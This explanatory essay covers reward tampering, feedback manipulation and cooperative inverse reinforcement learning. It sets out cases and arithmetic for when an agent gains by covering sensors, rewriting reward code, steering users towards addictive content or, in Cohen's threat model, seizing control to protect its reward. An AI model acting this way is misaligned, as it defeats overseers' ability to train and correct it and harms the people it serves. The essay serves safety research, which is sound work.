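# Feedback an AI Can Influence: Reward Tampering, Manipulation, and the Response of Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

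## Reward, human feedback and the assumption that the AI cannot touch them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores for its behaviour. Engineers have long used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it to train the language models behind chat assistants. The scores, or rewards, stand in for what the designers want, and they are reliable only while a high score means the job was done well. An AI system that acts in the same world as its scoring equipment, or that talks with the people who score it, may be able to raise its score in ways unrelated to the job. One proposed answer is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a 2016 framework in which the machine treats human feedback as evidence about its goal, rather than treating high feedback as the goal, as ordinary reinforcement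 learning does.

### The Markov decision process

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, distinguishes the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a number that the agent seeks to maximise over time.

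A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical form of this picture. It consists of six items, (S, A, p, f, r, γ):

- S, the set of states the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- p, the probabilities of the possible starting states;
- f, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action;
- r, the reward function, which assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s;
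- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything further back. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r(S₀, A₀) + γ·r(S₁, A₁) + γ²·r(S₂, A₂) + …

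For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might work in a single room that is either dirty or clean. The robot can sweep or wait, and the room starts dirty. Sweeping always leaves the room clean. If the robot waits, a dirty room stays dirty and a clean room becomes dirty one time in ten. The reward is 1 for waiting in a clean room, 0.5 for sweeping a clean room (the noise is a nuisance) and 0 for either action in a dirty room. With γ = 0.9, the policy "sweep when dirty, wait when clean" has an expected return of about 8.3. Always sweeping gives 4.5, and never sweeping gives 0.

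A learning algorithm can find the policy that earns the most reward without anyone programming it by hand. It tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that led to more reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes such training as a kind of search for a policy that maximises expected future reward.

### Where the formalism puts the source of reward

The robot can change the state of the room, but no action in A affects the reward function r, which is fixed as part of the problem definition before the first step. The robot can therefore increase its return only through the states and actions that r scores, which here means a clean floor and little noise. By convention, the computation of the reward counts as external to the agent even when it runs on the agent's own hardware, because the reward defines the task.

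The word "environment" can mislead here because it has two senses. In the textbook, it means everything that is not the agent, so the reward comes from the environment. Writers on AI safety often use it to mean the part of the world that the agent's actions can affect, which is the part the states describe, so they say that the theory places the reward mechanism outside the environment. Both descriptions fit the same mathematics, in which states change but the rule that turns them into numbers is not part of any state.

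A real vacuum cleaner has no access to r. Its reward comes from a dirt sensor, a cable and some code, all in the same flat as the robot. Suppose that the code reads a covered sensor as a clean floor, and that the robot can cover the sensor by pushing itself against a curtain. To describe this, the state has to include the sensor as well as the floor. We also have to distinguish two rewards that the simple model treated as one. The intended reward is the number the robot would receive if the reward process measured the task as the designers meant it to. The observed reward is the number it actually receives. When the robot waits in a dirty room with its sensor covered, the intended reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1.

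An MDP can also describe this situation if we take the observed reward as r. In that MDP, a robot that covers its sensor and waits forever collects the maximum reward at every later step, so it solves the problem very well. The mathematics is correct, but this MDP no longer describes the task the owner bought the robot for.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies such cases as problems of embedded agency, which arise when an agent is part of the environment it interacts with. It also notes that people often count the reward process as part of the agent. Whether or not it is counted that way, the reward process is physical, and some actions may affect it.

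### Training on human ratings

The vacuum cleaner's reward can be stated in one sentence, but nobody can write a comparable rule for "a helpful answer" or "a good summary". People can often recognise a helpful answer or a good summary when they see one, so designers turn to human judgement. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, people can give the rewards directly, or a computer program can compute them. That program can be a reward model, a neural network that has learned to predict how a person would rate a given behaviour.

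*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the arrangement as a loop. The user observes what the agent does and gives feedback, the feedback trains the reward model, and the reward model supplies the rewards that train the agent through reinforcement learning. For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the actions are the pieces of text the model adds to it.

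In a common version, raters read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. When the fit is good enough, the engineers use the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces new answers, most of which no person needs to read. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

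Fitting a reward function to human feedback and then optimising it as a separate step is called reward learning. During the optimising step, the reward model takes the place of r in the MDP. It looks like a fixed function from the agent's side, and it is one if the engineers never update it. But they often collect new ratings of the current model's answers and refit the reward model. The current answers then affect the ratings people give, which in turn affect the rewards in the next round.

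The feedback channel is everything that carries a judgement of the AI's behaviour back to it, including the sensors, the reward code, the reward model and the human raters. It can also include other AI systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training agents to help the user evaluate future tasks that are too complex for people to evaluate directly.

### The secure feedback assumption

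Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's actions cannot alter how its feedback is produced, so the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. Under this assumption, maximising the rewards received is the same as doing the specified task. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) named it the secure feedback assumption in *REALab*. REALab is a simulation platform they built at DeepMind to study agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

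The standard framework has a second limitation, in their account: it uses rewards for two different jobs without keeping them apart, and the difference matters especially once the secure feedback assumption no longer holds. A reward can evaluate a policy, by measuring how well it performs the intended task. It can also serve as feedback, the signal from which the policy learns. For the vacuum cleaner, the evaluation concerns the floor, and the feedback is whatever number arrives from the sensor. Kumar and colleagues assign the two jobs to different people: an environment designer, who poses the task, and an agent designer, who decides how the agent will learn it. (One person may of course play both parts.)

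| | Reward as evaluation | Reward as feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses it | environment designer | agent designer |
| Purpose | to measure success at the task | to train the policy |
| Visible to the agent | no | yes |
| Open to the agent's influence | no | yes |

The agent designer can choose any form of feedback, such as extra rewards for partial progress, or expert demonstrations with no reward at all. The designer can also build a working copy of the evaluation and train the agent on that. Using a copy does not make the feedback secure again, because the copy is a device in the world and its output is as open to influence as any other signal.

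Kumar and colleagues extend the MDP to what they call a corrupt feedback MDP. At step t the agent takes its action Aₜ and may also send a query Kₜ, for instance a question to its user. The true feedback is Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), where δ is the feedback function that the agent designer chose. The agent instead receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is a corruption function. If c always returns Dₜ₊₁ unchanged, feedback is secure and the ordinary theory applies. But c depends on Sₜ₊₁, the state after the agent has acted. Since the agent's actions help determine that state, they can also affect the feedback it receives.

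The running example is an automated personal assistant that can move a mouse cursor and send text to applications, and that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to her idealised preferences before any manipulation, and the corruption function accounts for the gap between those preferences and what she reports. To capture this gap, the state must include her state of mind and the information she has seen. Suppose the assistant steers her towards addictive games. Her wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and her ratings go up. An evening she would once have rated 3 out of 10 may now get an 8. The true reward is then 3 and the observed reward 8, even though she gave her rating sincerely and the code works as written.

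The example shows that the formalism treats a covered sensor and a changed mind alike, as differences between true and observed feedback. It also assumes that someone can identify the true preferences, and the phrase "before any manipulation" assumes a definition of manipulation. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even when the intuition about a case is clear. They also assume that the true reward function completely captures the user's preferences, which sets aside the separate problem of badly specified reward functions.

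For many systems, the secure feedback assumption is reasonable. In a simulated game, the reward channel is separate from the simulated world, so no move in the game can affect it. In robotics, the machines that compute the reward are often outside the area where the robot moves. An agent that learns only from records collected before it acts has little or no opportunity to influence them. However, Kumar and colleagues expect realistic uses of this method to alternate between learning and acting, which would let the agent influence later records.

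The separation is harder to maintain when the task and the feedback involve the same things. An assistant whose job is to talk to the person who rates it cannot avoid affecting that person's judgement, whereas a robot that stacks boxes can. Complicated measuring systems have a similar weakness even when no single rater is involved. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. It might find ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not. They also expect the danger to grow with the agent's ability, because a more capable agent can more easily find such actions and recognise that they increase its reward.

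They predicted in 2020 that influenceable feedback would become the norm in important applications, especially where people provide the feedback. They support this with imagined cases and general considerations about where influence is possible, rather than a survey of systems in use. These are good reasons to think the secure feedback assumption will often be false. Whether an agent will tamper with its feedback also depends on how hard the tampering is and whether the agent would gain from it under its objective.

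### The diagnosis and the proposed response

In *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, Ji and colleagues trace reward tampering and manipulation to this assumption. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, and manipulation is roughly influence on people that bypasses or exploits their reasoning. Ji and colleagues write that almost all earlier methods treat learning from feedback as separate from inference and control, and often implicitly treat the people who give feedback as outside the environment. In their view, the two failures occur "exactly when" feedback mechanisms that were supposedly outside the environment become part of it, and so come under the AI system's influence.

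Read strictly, "exactly when" means that tampering or manipulation never occurs without such influence and always occurs with it. Kumar and colleagues claim only that tampering requires influence, so in their view an agent can have access to its feedback without tampering with it.

The response that Ji and colleagues describe is CIRL. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines both players' payoffs, but the robot does not initially know that function. The human is thus modeled as another agent in the robot's environment rather than as a source of scores outside the model, and the robot has to infer what she wants from what she does.

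According to Ji and colleagues, this changes what the robot can gain from manipulation. In ordinary training, the specified objective is treated as unquestionably true, and human feedback counts only as far as that objective provides for it. In CIRL, the robot's objective is the human's true reward function, which no action of the robot can alter. If the robot manipulates the human, it corrupts its own source of information about the goal and gets no closer to achieving it. They present the approach as an attempt to eliminate the incentive to game human oversight, without strengthening the oversight itself, though they claim only that the framework "reduces" incentives for behaviour such as manipulation.

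## When an agent gains by influencing its feedback

An agent has reason to influence its feedback only if doing so raises the quantity it maximises. Writers on AI safety call such a means to an end an instrumental goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The robot vacuum cleaner has an instrumental goal to cover its dirt sensor, because it can reach the curtain and the code counts a covered sensor as a clean floor. The owner can remove this goal either by tying the curtain back, so that the robot can't cover the sensor, or by rewriting the code to score a covered sensor as 0, so that the robot gains nothing by covering it. The same definition applies to an agent that maximises something other than observed reward, with that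 quantity in place of observed reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that can help check for instrumental goals. It is a graph, made up of nodes that stand for variables and arrows between some of them. Squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark utilities (the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises), and circles, called chance nodes, mark everything else.

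A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y directly. A dotted arrow from X into a decision, called an information link, means that the agent knows X when it decides. The agent's policy can depend only on variables with these links to the decision. A full model adds to the diagram, for every chance and utility node, the probabilities of its values given the nodes that point to it.

For one step of the vacuum cleaner's work, five nodes are enough: the action A, the floor F, the sensor's cover C, the sensor reading O and the observed reward R. Two routes lead from the action to the reward:

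- A → F → O → R (the robot sweeps, and the sensor registers a clean floor);
- A → C → O → R (the robot covers the sensor, and the code takes the floor to be clean).

Both routes are directed paths. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses "path" for any sequence of neighbouring nodes, whichever way the arrows point, and "directed path" for one whose arrows all point the same way. F → O ← C is a path but not a directed one. The floor and the cover both affect the reading, but neither affects the other.

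The arrows describe what happens when someone changes a node, which can differ from what one learns by observing it. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with a farmer whose lawn sprinkler runs more in some seasons than in others. She learns something about the season, and so about the chance of rain, when she sees the sprinkler running, but not when she switches it on herself. An instrumental goal concerns what the agent can bring about, so a correlation between an event and high reward is not enough to make the event an instrumental goal.

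Given what the arrows mean, influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. In the diagram above, the cover C lies on such a path, so covering the sensor may be an instrumental goal. Suppose instead that the robot maximises the intended reward R\*, which depends on the floor and not on the reading. The path is then A → F → R\*, and C is not on it. The robot could still use the curtain to fool the sensor just as easily, but doing so would not increase R\*.

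If the robot acts a second time after seeing the reading, there is also a path C → O → A₂ → F₂ → R\*₂, where A₂ is the second action and F₂ and R\*₂ are the floor and the intended reward that follow. This path runs through the robot's own decision, so the reading matters to the robot only as information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general rule that if every path from a node to a utility passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental goal for influencing that node is to make it more informative about something else. The robot therefore has no reason to cover its sensor, though it may have reason to wipe dust off it.

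### What a diagram can rule out

An arrow in a diagram shows that one node can depend on another, but the probabilities behind the arrow may ignore the first node altogether. For example, if the owner rewrites the reward code so that a covered sensor scores 0, the arrows can stay the same even though the agent no longer gains by covering the sensor. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. The 2019 paper thus claims only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. It mentions one exception, an agent that has nothing to gain because its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

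A proof that the agent has no such incentive is also only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. The missing arrows are assumptions about the world, and if an engineer has overlooked a route from the robot to the reward code, that route will be missing from the diagram.

Ji and colleagues claim that reward tampering and manipulation occur "exactly when" the feedback mechanism comes under the AI system's influence. Influence is necessary, as Kumar and colleagues also hold, but not sufficient. The robot that maximises R\* has the same access to its sensor as the one that maximises R, but only the robot that maximises R can gain by covering the sensor. Even when an agent's objective depends on the feedback, the agent must be able to find a way to influence that feedback and carry it out, and it must gain more than it loses by doing so.

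An agent can also influence its feedback without an incentive to do so. A clumsy robot may get tangled in the curtain and cover its sensor by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit that behaviour. It removes only the tendency to seek the behaviour out.

### A worked example: ten steps

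Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.7 per step for honest work. It can also spend three steps without reward taking control of its reward process, after which it receives 1 per step without doing any work. Over T steps, honest work yields 0.7T and tampering yields T − 3. Tampering yields more when T − 3 > 0.7T, or T > 10.

| Steps (T) | Observed reward, honest work | Observed reward, tampering |
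| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 70 | 97 |

The intended reward from tampering is 0 in every row, because no work gets done.

The same agent in the same world therefore does the job when it plans at most ten steps ahead and abandons it when it plans further. The discount factor γ has a similar effect. If the task never ends, honest work is worth 0.7/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth γ³/(1 − γ), so tampering is worth more when γ³ exceeds 0.7, which happens when γ is above about 0.89. A designer who raises γ from 0.85 to 0.95 to encourage longer planning would therefore make tampering worth more than honest work, even though the reward hasn't changed.

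An agent's capabilities affect whether it gains from tampering. An agent that needs only one step to take control gains on any task of four steps or more, while one that needs thirty steps gains only when the task is longer than 100. The attempt may also fail. If it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the owner switches the agent off permanently when it fails, the agent gains only on tasks longer than 24 steps. If the probability of success is 0.7 or less, it never gains. Being good at the honest task reduces the gain from tampering. An agent that earns 0.95 per step by honest work gains from tampering only on tasks longer than 60 steps, and one that earns the full 1 never gains.

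All of this assumes that the agent knows the option exists. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to take three particular actions in a row by chance, and it gets no reward until it completes all three. If it tries each action one time in twenty, it will complete the sequence about once in 8,000 attempts. An agent with a good model of its surroundings can work out what the actions would do before trying any of them.

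### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents would find a way to influence their feedback and use it. They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from its observations, and find that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. Suppose people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

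Cohen explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box is always right, any remaining problem comes from passing the number to the agent. Two models of the world fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees.

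To conclude from this that an agent would tamper, Cohen needs several premises. The first is that an agent above a certain level of skill has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns reward and the rest earning it.

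Cohen then assumes that an advanced agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes judging when information is worth the effort of getting it. If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and only five rewards remain, testing them is a waste of time. If the two are comparably likely, the test takes little effort, and many future rewards depend on the result, the agent should run it. Cohen does not think this assumption holds for every possible agent, since he has designed one for which it fails, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents for which it holds.

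The proximal model must also be plausible enough to be worth testing, which depends on the setting. For a chess program, the hypothesis that winning produces reward is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet is simulating the game and producing the reward, so the program would never test the second. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

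The agent must be able to test the two models without losing much reward. In the thought experiment, it can do so by putting a piece of paper with the number 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The camera reads the number on the paper and the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model.

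The remaining question is whether the agent can secure control of what the camera sees. Cohen assumes that this is probably possible for an agent with enough freedom of action, and he thinks the best way to do it would be to take over the world. A smaller intervention would leave people able to remove the paper or switch the agent off. An agent that only maximises expected reward also has no built-in sense of having done enough. If more resources reduce its chance of losing reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will use them. (The published argument has a further premise, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.)

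The misunderstanding may persist even if we try to train it away by covering the camera a few times and pressing a button that means "this reward does not count". A modified proximal model, "reward equals the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", fits the new data as well as the distal model does. On Hear This Idea, Cohen allows that enough corrections of this kind might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and he would like people to investigate whether this could work.

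The argument has little force for a chess program, or for any agent with a horizon so short that it would lose more reward by experimenting than it could gain. For a capable agent with long-term plans in the physical world, most of the premises look reasonable to me, but only if the agent is in fact trying to get reward, which they all assume.

### The objection that trained networks need not seek reward

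Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that condition in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In many learning algorithms, reward multiplies the update to the network, so a high reward after an action makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent reward or care about it. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may end up with the goal of putting away rubbish, rather than the goal of getting reward. It may even understand that pressing its own reward button would produce a lot of reward, and decline to press it because the resulting updates would make it care about the button instead of the rubbish.

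In the ten-step example, an agent that has only ever worked honestly has never received the higher reward that follows tampering, so the algorithm has never had an occasion to strengthen the three actions that lead to it. The fact that tampering would earn more reward does not by itself give the network the aim of tampering.

One reply is Cohen's video game example. When an agent has to find out during the task what earns reward, it can do well only by treating reward as evidence of success and looking for its source. It will behave much the same in the game whether it does this because it values reward or because it likes winning. This reply is convincing for the games, but it is a further step to say that the agent would apply the same strategy everywhere, including to the cable that carries its reward.

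Turner also uses the example of people, who learn partly from reward signals in the brain but mostly do not devote their lives to maximising them. This is weak evidence about a network that gets all its aims from training, because people are born with many of their drives.

The objection doesn't rule out that an agent with no interest in reward would still influence its feedback. Turner's essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. The rubbish-collecting robot, for example, could guard the button so that nobody can use it to train the robot to stop caring about collecting rubbish.

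Turner's point is compatible with the diagrams, which show what would raise the objective and do not describe a network's intentions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes instrumental goals as actual means to reward that matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, and leaves open whether using them takes advanced causal reasoning. A network could also acquire a habit of tampering without understanding it, if it tampered during training and then received reward.

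### When training selects for influence

Krueger and colleagues studied which training procedures lead an algorithm to change its own future inputs, an effect called auto-induced distributional shift. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

They distinguish between an incentive being present and being revealed. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

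To find out when incentives stay hidden, they built a very simple test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the reward at the next step, much as the three unrewarded steps lead to higher rewards later. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that only the present reward should count and the agent should always defect. An agent trained with an ordinary learning algorithm almost always defected.

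They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward was the same and each learner still had a discount factor of 0, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had improved their present score. Cooperation also appeared when the researchers replaced this selection step with another outer algorithm that optimised the total reward over several steps. The relevant horizon in the ten-step example can therefore be that of the whole training procedure, even when each learner looks only one step ahead.

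A second cause appeared in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs without outer selection, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its previous action, its value estimates for cooperating and defecting came out nearly equal. The algorithm had picked up a correlation between action and reward like the one the farmer sees between her sprinkler and the rain. An agent can thus acquire a habit of influencing its future inputs without planning ahead.

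Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both the users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training improved the accuracy of its predictions sooner and also made the users change faster. At equal accuracy, it changed users more than ordinary training did only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the opportunity to influence users. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase a system's influence while the performance measure stays the same. It provides no evidence about how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation.

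They tried to hide the incentive again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to the next learner to arrive. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

### Online and offline training

In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while it acts in the world where its rewards are computed. If tampering raises its reward, the next update can make the agent more likely to tamper again. In offline training, the agent learns from records it can no longer alter.

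This hides some incentives, but Krueger and colleagues consider it a potentially brittle safeguard, because engineers who don't know it is hiding an incentive may reveal that incentive by changing something else. The content of the records also matters. If they show an earlier agent taking the three unrewarded steps and then receiving a reward of 1 per step, an offline learner can learn that the sequence leads to reward and repeat it after deployment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* models the online case and expects many of its results to carry over to offline training in some form, but leaves the details to later work. The two cases become more similar when engineers alternate between training and deployment, which Kumar and colleagues expect engineers to do.

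## Reward tampering and how it differs from gaming a reward

The robot vacuum cleaner could raise its observed reward by covering its dirt sensor or by rewriting the code that turns sensor readings into rewards. Both are reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* divides into two kinds. Rewriting the code is reward function tampering, which changes the implemented reward function, usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and outputs the agent's reward. Covering the sensor is reward-input tampering, which leaves that function unchanged but falsifies the information it takes in.

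### Tampering with the reward function

An agent can influence its reward function without tampering with it. If the vacuum cleaner keeps missing the crumbs under the table, and its owner notices and corrects the code, the robot's behaviour has led to a new reward function, which is how the owner wants it to work. To distinguish tampering from such cases, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* introduces "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function). The user assumes, perhaps without saying so, that these conditions will hold, and hopes that under them the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Typical conditions are that the agent does not change the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains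 the function.

In the formal version, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action pairs. This makes the definition precise, but the designers have to supply the set. If they overlook a way to reach the reward code and their set permits it, an agent that uses it is not tampering in the formal sense, even though they would object.

Wireheading is a common name for the most direct form of function tampering, in which the agent alters the source code of its reward function or the code's output, though some writers use the word more loosely. A 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner provides a biological parallel. They placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats soon pressed the button that activated it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular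 sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score, so even a simulated game does not always keep the reward out of the player's reach.

In feedback tampering, the agent acts less directly, by interfering with how people train or update the reward function. Suppose a robot receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Because this changes the reward function, it is also a form of function tampering. When the feedback consists of human ratings, feedback tampering overlaps with manipulation.

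### Tampering with the input

A reward function usually can't directly access the facts that matter for the task. It relies on observations, which its designers assume are related to those facts in a certain way. Some variation in this relationship is harmless. For instance, if a robot's reward depends on its camera image, the image changes whenever the robot turns its head. An agent tampers with the input when it changes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its satellite receiver, use it to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

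The definition refers to the facts that matter for the task because a definition based on the state of the world as a whole would miss cases like a photograph taped in front of a camera. The camera still shows what is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole has not changed, but its picture no longer depends on whether the floor is clean.

Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme version of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the agent's environment into an inner environment, which stands for the ordinary world, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary act in the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. At first, it passes every observation on unchanged.

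Their reinforcement learning agent finds its reward, a number between 0 and 1, inside its observations, so it can program the box to show it a 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the reward it expects per step if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when P exceeds P × r̄ + 1 − P, which is the same as

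P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.7 per step from honest work will use the box once it is about 77 per cent sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner. An agent that expects only 0.2 needs to be about 56 per cent sure. As in the ten-step example, an agent has less reason to tamper when it does well at the honest task.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that do not maximise reward. One reaches its goal when its observations show a certain pattern, so it programs the box to produce that pattern. Another earns utility by predicting its next observation, so it makes the box output something easy to predict. Only an agent that maximises its knowledge of the environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Replacing reward with another objective therefore does not remove the problem if the agent still measures its success by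 observations it can falsify.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement learning agent's best policy became the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. This is because once the box guarantees a reward of 1, the agent can lose reward only by losing its code. Cohen similarly expects an advanced agent to spend its resources on protecting its reward. Ring and Orseau's results concern ideal agents that no computer could run, and most of the results are arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

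*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats the delusion box problem as another name for reward-input tampering. This fits the agent with the observed goal exactly. For the reinforcement learning agent, the classification depends on what counts as the reward function. If it is the rule this agent uses to read a reward off its observation, the box falsifies the rule's input, which is reward-input tampering. If it is whatever produced the reward in the inner environment, the box overwrites that function's output, which is wireheading.

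### Rocks and diamonds

A small grid world illustrates both forms of tampering. The agent walks from tile to tile and can push a rock or a diamond by walking into it. The user wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. In the simplest version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in the goal area, and the agent cannot tamper with it.

The version for function tampering replaces the fixed plus and minus with two parameters, here called w_D and w_R, that are part of the grid:

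R = w_D × (diamonds in goal area) + w_R × (rocks in goal area)

Each parameter has its own tile, which switches the parameter between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on it. When the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters take their intended values, w_D = +1 and w_R = −1. At the start these values are reversed, so the implemented reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter tiles.

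With one diamond and one rock, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Parameters | Only the diamond in the goal area | Only the rock | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start (w_D = −1, w_R = +1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user (w_D = +1, w_R = −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The intended reward always follows the middle row. If an agent visits the user and then fetches the diamond, its observed and intended rewards are both 1. A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, instead avoids the user and steps once on the tile for w_D, which leaves both parameters at +1. (If it had visited the user first, one step on the tile for w_R would have had the same effect.) It then pushes everything it can into the goal area, because every object there now adds to its observed reward. With the diamond and the rock both in place, it observes a reward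 of 2 per step while the intended reward is 0. No other parameter setting could give it more, since +1 is the highest value either parameter can take.

Visiting the user also changes the reward function, and it changes both parameters, while the tampering agent needs to change only one. Whether an agent has tampered therefore depends on whether the change happened in the way the user intended, not on how much influence the agent had.

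In the second version of the grid, the reward formula stays fixed, but the agent can fake its observations. The agent sees only four tiles next to it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view. The fakes move with the agent, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens, and an attempt to add a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, so it doesn't need to move any real ones.

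In this grid, the agent and the reward function share the same observations, so the fakes also hide part of the world from the agent. This can give the agent a reason not to tamper if it still needs to see where it is going. That reason no longer applies when the agent and the reward function have separate sensors. For example, a vacuum cleaner that steers by a camera and earns its reward through a dirt sensor can cover the dirt sensor and steer as well as before.

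### Why a plain Markov decision process cannot show tampering

An ordinary Markov decision process can describe the grid with the parameter tiles. Its state consists of the positions of the agent and the objects, together with the values of w_D and w_R, and its reward is a fixed function of this state. In this description, the agent's detour across the tile for w_D is a move like any other, and it leads to states with higher reward.

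Consider a children's video game in which rocks lose the player points until the player steps on a coloured tile, after which they are worth as much as diamonds. Such a game can have exactly the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards as the grid, but in the game the same route is good play. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone that the agent tampered in the grid and not in the game.

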